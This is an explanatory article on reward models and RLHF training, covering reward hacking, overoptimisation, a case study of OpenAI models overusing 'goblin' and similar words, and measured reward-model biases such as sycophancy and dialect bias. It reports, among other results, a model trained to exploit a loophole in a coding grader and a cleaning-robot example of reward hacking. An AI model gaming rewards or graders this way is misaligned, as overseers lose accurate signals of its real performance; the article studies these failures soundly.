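# Reward model bias and feedback loops in the training of text generators

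## What is a reward model, and how does it train a text generator?

A reward model is a computer model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, in which the text generator tries out answers and shifts towards those that earned a high reward. Researchers call the text generator the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. When the reward model has learned to score answers from people's choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

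Developers need such a measure because a language model only continues text after its first training. Hanada notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) that it may follow a question with a list of similar questions. To turn it into an assistant, someone has to specify what a good answer is. A program can check the answer to a sum, but nobody has a formula for a good letter of condolence, and Lambert considers a complete one impossible in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

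Developers have people judge a limited number of answers, fit a model to those judgements, and use the model to score the rest. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and the same person may score the same answer differently on another day. Training also produces answers faster than any team of raters could read them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, samples between 4,096 and 8,192 answers at every step of its stages for mathematics, code and instruction following.

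### From example answers to comparisons

Most pipelines follow the order in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers had hired contractors, 40 in all, write good answers and then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches a model the right general manner, but it needs expensive examples, and there is seldom a single correct answer that a person could write to demonstrate qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give this as the reason for the next step, since people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

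The contractors therefore also ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Records of such choices are called preference data. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, in some early work, an eight-point scale without ties. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary signal before training, which shows only which answer the rater preferred. Both answers may be wrong, so the preferred one isn't necessarily good, and the record doesn't include the reason for the choice.

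Which model wrote the answers also matters, because models differ in their patterns of writing. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on outputs of the current model or its close relatives. Some companies also show users of the product two answers and ask them to pick one. The people who choose between answers determine which preferences the model is trained to match. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to "human values" in general.

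### Fitting the scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole until its scores account for the raters' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

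P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let A score 1.0 and B score 0.5. Then exp(1.0) is about 2.72 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, and A wins with probability 2.72 / 4.37, or about 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. In the example, this loss is 0.47 if the rater picked A and 0.97 if the rater picked B, so the choices that the scores predicted badly change the scores most.

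The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.0 and 100.5 predict the same 62% as any other pair half a point apart, and zero has no special meaning. Chang and colleagues ran one open reward model over several public preference datasets. The preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, with the rejected answers four or five points lower in each. The lower average doesn't show that the second dataset has worse answers.

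The formula doesn't represent raters' reasons either. Suppose that raters pick the answer with bullet points 62% of the time when two answers are equal in substance. The best-fitting reward model then adds half a point for bullet points, just as it would for a slightly better explanation preferred at the same rate. The basic model also assumes that all raters share one scale. Raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated scores.

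### Training the policy against the scores

In the last step the policy generates answers, which researchers call rollouts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed too far, this ends in gibberish, for a reason that Hanada puts plainly: texts that make sense are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words, yet the reward model assigns a score to every string, and some of the nonsense will score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, typically the SFT model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the π that maximises

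E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over those same answers. It is zero while the policy has not moved, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

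π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The ideal policy is thus the starting model with new weights on its answers. An answer that π₀ would never give stays impossible. Between two answers, the odds change by a factor of exp(gap / β), so the same gap in score has a larger effect when β is small. Multiplying every reward by a constant c does the same as dividing β by c, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Two reward models can therefore agree on the order of every pair of answers and still train different policies.

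Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is impossible to compute in practice, so practical methods approximate the solution or avoid computing the sum. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on about 31,000 prompts. PPO raises the probability of answers that score better than an auxiliary network predicted. It removes any further gain once an answer's probability has changed by a set proportion, say 20%, since the policy last generated a batch of answers.

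Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the auxiliary network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and credits each one with its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Chang and colleagues worked out that this division can give a narrow lead as much credit as a wide one. If one answer in a group of 16 succeeds and the rest all get the same lower reward, the successful answer's credit is 3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point. They dropped the division in a stage where the grading was noisy.

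Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the equation for π* to express the reward as r = β log(π*/π₀) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

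### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

PPO, GRPO and best-of-N work with any numerical reward, and a scalar reward model like the one described above is only one source. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers, often after writing out its reasoning. Developers can turn its verdict into a number by taking the probability it assigns to the word that names the winner. *RRC* (2026), a paper on training with such judges, uses this method as its baseline. A judge may also work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In its review of earlier work, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) distinguishes fixed rubrics from those specific to a single query. People can read and amend a rubric, whereas a scalar model's criteria are somewhere in its weights. None of these sources is safe from bias, because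 even a judge that applies a rubric has biases of its own.

For mathematics and code, developers in 2026 mostly prefer automatic checks, such as comparing a result with the known answer or running a program against tests. Learned rewards cover tasks that can't be checked this way. In the eight-stage recipe of Chang and colleagues, automatic checks supply the reward for mathematics and code, a judge with a rubric grades instruction following, and a learned Bradley–Terry reward model comes in only at the end, for open-ended quality. They put it last to limit how long the policy can exploit it. That stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts with an LLM judge, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. But the reward model could not reliably assess answers to prompts with complex constraints, and when the team tried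 a more varied set of prompts, scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the kind of reward separately, and found that automatic checks alone were not enough for open-ended tasks. Training with a checker reached a plateau on these tasks whatever the prompts, and further gains required a reward model. Conversely, training with a reward model on chat prompts came surprisingly close to training with a checker on mathematics. These experiments covered single answers without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to long tasks that use tools.

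Scalar reward models are no longer universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes dropping them for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge, using rubric-guided data, and is trained in both roles at once. According to the report, this gives highly robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. But writing and grading now use the same weights, so a preference that shows in the writing may well show in the grading too.

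### Bias, reward hacking and feedback loops

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward is the quality that people want from the answer. The two can differ from the start because the reward model is flawed, the gap can widen as the policy trains, and its effects can end up in the data used for later training. These are different failures, and fixing one may not fix the others.

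Reward model bias is a consistent tendency to give higher scores to answers with a trait that people do not want or do not care about. The half point for bullet points would be a bias if readers gain nothing from them. The bias exists before anyone trains a policy, and a researcher can measure it by scoring suitable answers with the reward model. How much harm it does depends on the training that follows. With a large β, the policy may hardly change.

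Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Hanada gives the common example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it detects no rubbish, so it breaks its own camera. In text, the result can be repetition, padding or an exaggerated style. Reward hacking can exploit a known bias, but it can also occur without one. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that raters made and still be wrong about kinds of answers they never saw, and training moves the policy towards answers whose scores are too high. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which researchers test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers that a policy trained against it produces. Good results on the audit distribution do not guarantee good results on the policy-induced distribution.

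Overoptimisation is training so far against a proxy reward that the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. A policy can hack its reward in small ways while its answers improve on the whole; with overoptimisation the net effect of further training has turned negative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the turn in a simulation, with a "gold" reward model in the part of the human raters. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed the curve

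R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of its training data. The score climbs, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall and asks how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons behind the proxy.

The KL penalty did not remove the problem in the 2022 experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but produced no measurable gain in the gold score at that distance. DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as a substitute for true reward.

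A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data, scores or preferences that later train it or its successor. The standard method includes one such loop, known as iterated RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons of outputs from the current best policy, fit a new reward model to them and train a new policy. New comparisons let raters mark down a bad habit, but if the raters like the habit, the next reward model will score it even higher. Ratings from users of a finished product can create a similar loop.

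Developers also use model outputs as example answers for fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about nine million samples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. A habit learned from such examples is already part of π₀ when reinforcement learning begins, and a KL penalty on distance from π₀ then helps preserve it.

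## How did creature words spread through OpenAI's models?

Between November 2025 and April 2026, people noticed that OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, is the main source on the case. It traces how a biased reward introduced one mostly harmless trait into the policy, and how that trait then entered the data for a later model.

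### The first signs

Soon after GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

These percentages come without absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean a word went from 4 to 11 answers in a million, or from 4 to 11 in a thousand. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. No test score had dropped, no training metric had jumped, and a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless. The company thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

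The habit became hard to miss with GPT-5.4. In a Hacker News post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". Reports like this illustrate the habit but don't show how common it was, since people who never saw the word had no reason to post.

### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and each came with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor, undercut pretension with playful language, and acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

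Given these shares, if 100,000 responses contained 300 goblins, the Nerdy personality would account for 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the goblins, or 8 goblins per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 100 goblins, or about 0.1 per 100. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblins on average as other responses, and this ratio doesn't depend on the assumed total of 300.

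OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the uneven spread alone doesn't show that training was responsible. A request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins sometimes, and people who choose a nerdy mentor may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a third-party blog post, reports that use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. Assuming that these figures are right, that the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and that the remaining personalities behaved like the default, GPT-5.2 used "goblin" only about twice as often in Nerdy responses as in others. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt in between, something in the newer model's training must have changed.

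### The audit of the rewards

Creature words had become more common over several releases, so OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches a model to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not.

Keeping the task the same matters because algorithms such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Training doesn't favor goblins when every answer to a question about folklore gets the same high reward, but if the one answer with a goblin in it gets a higher reward than the rest, training makes that answer more likely.

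The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words than to outputs without them. This is a reward model bias by the definition used earlier, although OpenAI did not specify whether the signal came from a scalar reward model or an LLM judge.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets, not answers, in which the reward favoured the creature words. OpenAI didn't publish how large the advantage was or how many datasets there were. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour those words by chance about 1.3% of the time. So the preference was probably real, but it could have been anything from slight to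 strong.

The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because two rollouts for the same task differ in many other ways. An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI reported no such test. The distinction matters for repairing the reward, but less for predicting the result of training, because if goblins tend to come with playfulness, rewarding either one will produce more goblins.

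Nobody has explained why this reward favoured creatures in particular. OpenAI wrote only that it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures. One guess is that these metaphors are an easy way to meet the instructions, since "legal goblins" is playful and makes a dull subject strange in two words, but a pun or a joke about physics would meet them too.

### Transfer beyond the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt, to see whether the style was transferring. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

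The same relative increase can correspond to very different absolute increases. In a hypothetical case, mentions might rise fivefold both with the system prompt, from 1% to 5% of answers, and without it, from 0.02% to 0.1%. If training had made the words more likely in general, similar relative increases would be likely to result. The model uses the same weights whatever its system prompt, and raising a rare word's log-odds by a fixed amount multiplies its probability by almost the same factor in every context.

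The result fits transfer, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. The samples with and without the prompt came from one model as it trained, so anything else in training that favoured creature words would have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would serve as a control. If mentions outside the personality stayed flat in that run, the case for transfer would be very strong. OpenAI has not published such a run, and wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* was less careful and reported as fact that a feedback loop had spread the habit to other modes.

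The figures for the default personality also fit poorly with this account. If its use of "goblin" fell by 3.2% while Nerdy use grew about fortyfold, then users did not see equal relative growth in the two personalities between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The tracked samples may have come from a different model, or later stages of training may have reversed the growth in the default personality. OpenAI did not address the discrepancy.

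Experiments on small open models offer some help. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, took the goblin case as a starting point and asked when a habit that a model learns under one system prompt will appear under others. They had a model answer 10,000 user prompts as a nerdy, playful mentor who must always include a goblin, kept the answers that did, and fine-tuned models on them. In one experiment they trained the habit under the default prompt, under a second system prompt, or under first one and then the other. These are the shares of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three choices of second prompt:

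| Training | Under the second prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then second prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the models learned a habit only under the second prompt, it appeared almost only under that prompt. Once they had some of the same habit under the default prompt, further training under the second prompt left it common everywhere. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits tended to be more confined to the training prompt when the model's internal state under that prompt was further from its state under the default prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

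These experiments used supervised training, whereas the goblins in OpenAI's models came from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran one test with reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a loophole in the grader. They trained the model under a prompt that described it as an expert Python programmer. Before training, the model never used the loophole. Afterwards, it used the loophole in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 41.8% with no system prompt. So a reward applied in one context can change behaviour in others, as OpenAI proposed. But this isn't guaranteed, and a programmer prompt is a more usual setting for a coding problem than a nerdy mentor prompt is for ordinary conversation.

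### The loop through fine-tuning data

A reward can only affect a model while it is part of training. OpenAI's explanation for the persistence of the habit therefore includes a second route, through example answers. It described the cycle in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn a high reward contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more frequent in the policy's rollouts.
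4. Developers reuse some of these rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model that imitates the examples produces the word even more readily.

That model's own rollouts can then supply the next set of examples. The fourth step matters most, because from there on the habit can continue without the biased reward. In SFT a model learns to reproduce an entire example answer, including words that had nothing to do with why someone selected it. If the example appears without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style. The habit would then start to appear under the default prompt, which is what made it spread in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

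OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which it classed as tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The search found creature words in the data, which the loop requires, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the spread. OpenAI gave no number for the "many" examples it found, and did not report how many of them came from rollouts that the Nerdy reward had favoured. Some of the words were surely appropriate, as in answers to people who wanted a fantasy story. To measure the effect of the loop, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the reused rollouts and once without them. No such comparison is public. There is thus some direct evidence that the reward affected the rollouts, but the effect of the reused rollouts on the next model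 is a plausible inference.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the personality's former users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, the shares given above imply a fall of about two-thirds. But withdrawing a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights or the next model's training data, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

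GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It doesn't show whether the reward or the fine-tuning data did more to sustain the habit, because OpenAI's timeline is consistent with either.

According to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a repost of a press report, the outside evaluation site Arena.ai also measured an increase in mentions of goblins, gremlins and trolls in GPT-5.5, especially when the model was not in high-thinking mode. When one user shared the model's remark about a "little perf gremlin", an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

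In a much smaller test, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked several models what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 brought up goblins in none of ten attempts. This is compatible with the other reports, because the habit was using metaphors in unrelated answers, not choosing goblins as a topic. Ten attempts are also very few, since a word that appears in one conversation in ten would be absent from all ten about 35% of the time.

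### The fixes

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature words, which stops reinforcement learning from encouraging them. It also filtered training data that contained these words, which keeps new models from imitating them. But such a filter depends on its list of words, and a model with a general tendency to use whimsical metaphors could still use a creature that is not on the list.

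Neither change could help GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed its goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Coding gave the model many chances to mention them because, as *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* points out, software bugs and unreliable tests are easy to describe as mischievous creatures. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex that forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had published on GitHub with the open-source code for Codex. Users found it within days of the model's release, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* presents the company's post as a response to the attention that followed. OpenAI also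 included a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted the creatures back.

An instruction like this reduces a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a more serious behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model until it accepted every harmful request in their test, then added a system prompt that told it to refuse them. The model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, while the same model before fine-tuning accepted none under that prompt.

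### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, one of the company's researchers announced that the problem was fixed and that the model would now mention goblins in moderation, where they were cute or fitting. The report gives no rate of goblin mentions to compare with earlier models. A large drop would fit OpenAI's explanation but would not show which repair worked, since the company changed both the reward and the data.

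There is even less evidence about the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, but no heading for verbal tics. System cards deal mainly with safety, so the omission is not evidence either way about whether the model overuses words like "goblin".

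## Which biases do reward models have, and where do they come from?

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward signal that outsiders cannot examine. But many other reward models are public, and researchers have measured their biases. Some of these biases concern the form of an answer, such as its length or how certain it sounds. Others concern people and values, and for these it is harder to say what an unbiased score would be.

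*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest set of tests, covering five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline, but they started from different language models, one a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the others Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The Llama version led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. The fourth model, from the research institute AllenAI, also started from Llama. The fifth is a much weaker model from 2023, built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

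### Length, hedging and agreement

Most of the tests used questions with a known answer, so the researchers could change one trait of an answer without changing whether it was right. To test for length bias, they prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and from these attempts they took a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct answer with much more explanation, averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should rank the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

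For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. They used four sets of questions, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for an expression of uncertainty, they wanted the scores to follow the order

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

If the answer is right, doubt adds nothing. If it is wrong, a warning is better than none.

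The test for agreement with the user added a suggested answer to the user's message. It included only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. The table gives the results in per cent, except for the hedging column, which is in percentage points.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
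|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance on short answers, so its 83.7% on long ones must come from their length rather than the mathematics. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The AllenAI model ranked the correct answer first 25 percentage points less often when that answer was long than when it was short.

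The newer models may not penalise length everywhere. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the rewards of all five models rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 for the leading model to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may be better there, or prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores in general. Fein and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday instructions. Among answers to the same instruction, the correlation between reward and length was −0.06 for the AllenAI model and positive for the other four, up to 0.17. The penalty in the table therefore applies to padded mathematics solutions, and the same reward model may favour a longer answer to a request for travel advice.

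The bias against hedging was more uniform. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was hedged. In school mathematics, the leading model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of the mathematics questions and in no more than 10% of any other set. The hedged wrong answer scored higher than the direct wrong one more than half the time in only one of the twenty combinations of reward model and question set.

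Fein and colleagues found that the leading reward model favoured direct answers almost as consistently on questions it couldn't answer, where caution would be reasonable, as on those it could. On MMLU, the set of academic questions, it scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version in 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. In another test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. The correlation between that label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 at best, and zero for DeBERTa.

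All five models also tended to rank a wrong answer first when the user suggested it, although each had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For the leading model, it was 51.0% on the mathematics questions but only 11.7% on PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set with believable wrong answers. Accuracy also fell when the user suggested the right answer, to 60.2% for DeBERTa and 89.3% for the leading model (last column of the table). It should have stayed at 100%, because the models had ranked the right answer first on all of these questions beforehand. Agreement with the user can't explain the drop, but perhaps adding any opinion to the prompt disturbs the scores. The test covers only one kind of sycophancy, agreement on facts, and not flattery or praise for a bad plan.

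### Answer position and familiar styles

Reward models can also favour an option for its position in a list, which has even less to do with quality. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option at A, B, C or D in multiple-choice questions and measured accuracy at each position. For school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. When they listed the options in an ordinary sentence instead, the leading model's accuracy in mathematics differed by 24.3 points between questions with the correct option first and those with it last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others generally favoured the first. The effect was much smaller in other subjects, and for the leading model it disappeared in the reasoning set. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions,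 so the damage in ordinary use may be limited, but users do ask chatbots to choose from lists.

Reward models can also be biased towards certain formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold text and paragraph breaks among the features they can favour regardless of how helpful the answer is.

A subtler possibility is that a reward model favours text that sounds like a particular language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues needed a measure of how typical a text is of one model compared with others. They first computed how probable model m finds an answer y to prompt x, per byte of text:

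s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

Text that is easy to predict scores highly with every model, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other language models. A positive difference means the text is more typical of model m than of the others. They then correlated this difference with the reward, using 4,800 answers by 24 language models.

The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute size for each reward model, but some individual ones were larger. For the smallest Skywork model, the reward had a correlation of 0.37 with how typical a text was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in the ranking of rewards. All five reward models, including those that started from Llama or DeBERTa, had their highest correlation with this same Qwen model, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reward models favour text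 typical of related models. The pattern may reflect a bias towards a familiar style, as Fein and colleagues believe, or text of the kind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes may have been better than the rest of the sample. Their test didn't control for any measure of quality, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Single words and dialects

Questions of value have no answer key, so researchers have checked whether reward models agree with one another and with people. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of one, and the vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

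Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The Gemma-based model put variants of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was its second-lowest token.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users on more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. This means that two reward models order roughly 78% of pairs the same way, and a reward model and the users roughly 65%, where chance would give 50%. The users ranked the item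 "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

The researchers suspect that this comes from training for harmlessness. If the names of groups appear mostly in hateful answers that raters rejected, a reward model may learn to give the names themselves low scores. The researchers did not test this explanation. The comparison with the website also has weaknesses, because its users are volunteers who see pictures and choose between two items instead of judging an answer to a question. Still, the gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain by these differences alone.

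Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 comparisons from the original RewardBench and used a set of rules to rewrite both prompts and answers in African American Language. They then tested whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave away the PIN higher when the text was in African American Language.

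All 17 models also gave lower scores to the rewritten answers than to the originals, but this may be because some of the rewriting was awkward. Speakers of the dialect had rated the output of some of the rules as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. These scores are hard to interpret too, because the texts had no prompt. The loss of accuracy was also measured on the rewritten texts, so a test with natural prompts and answers in the dialect would be more convincing.

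### One set of choices, many possible rewards

A comparison doesn't record the rater's reasons, so reward functions based on quite different qualities can explain the same choices equally well. A reward model trained on those choices can therefore learn biases.

Suppose that only two traits matter, the quality of the explanation, q, and the length, ℓ, and that the reward is

r = a·q + b·ℓ.

Suppose also that in every comparison one answer is one unit better explained and one unit longer, and that raters choose it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that requires a score gap of 1, so a + b = 1. Several pairs of weights fit the data equally well. With a = 1 and b = 0, the reward model rewards only explanation. With a = 0 and b = 1, it rewards only length, and with a = 2 and b = −1, it penalises length.

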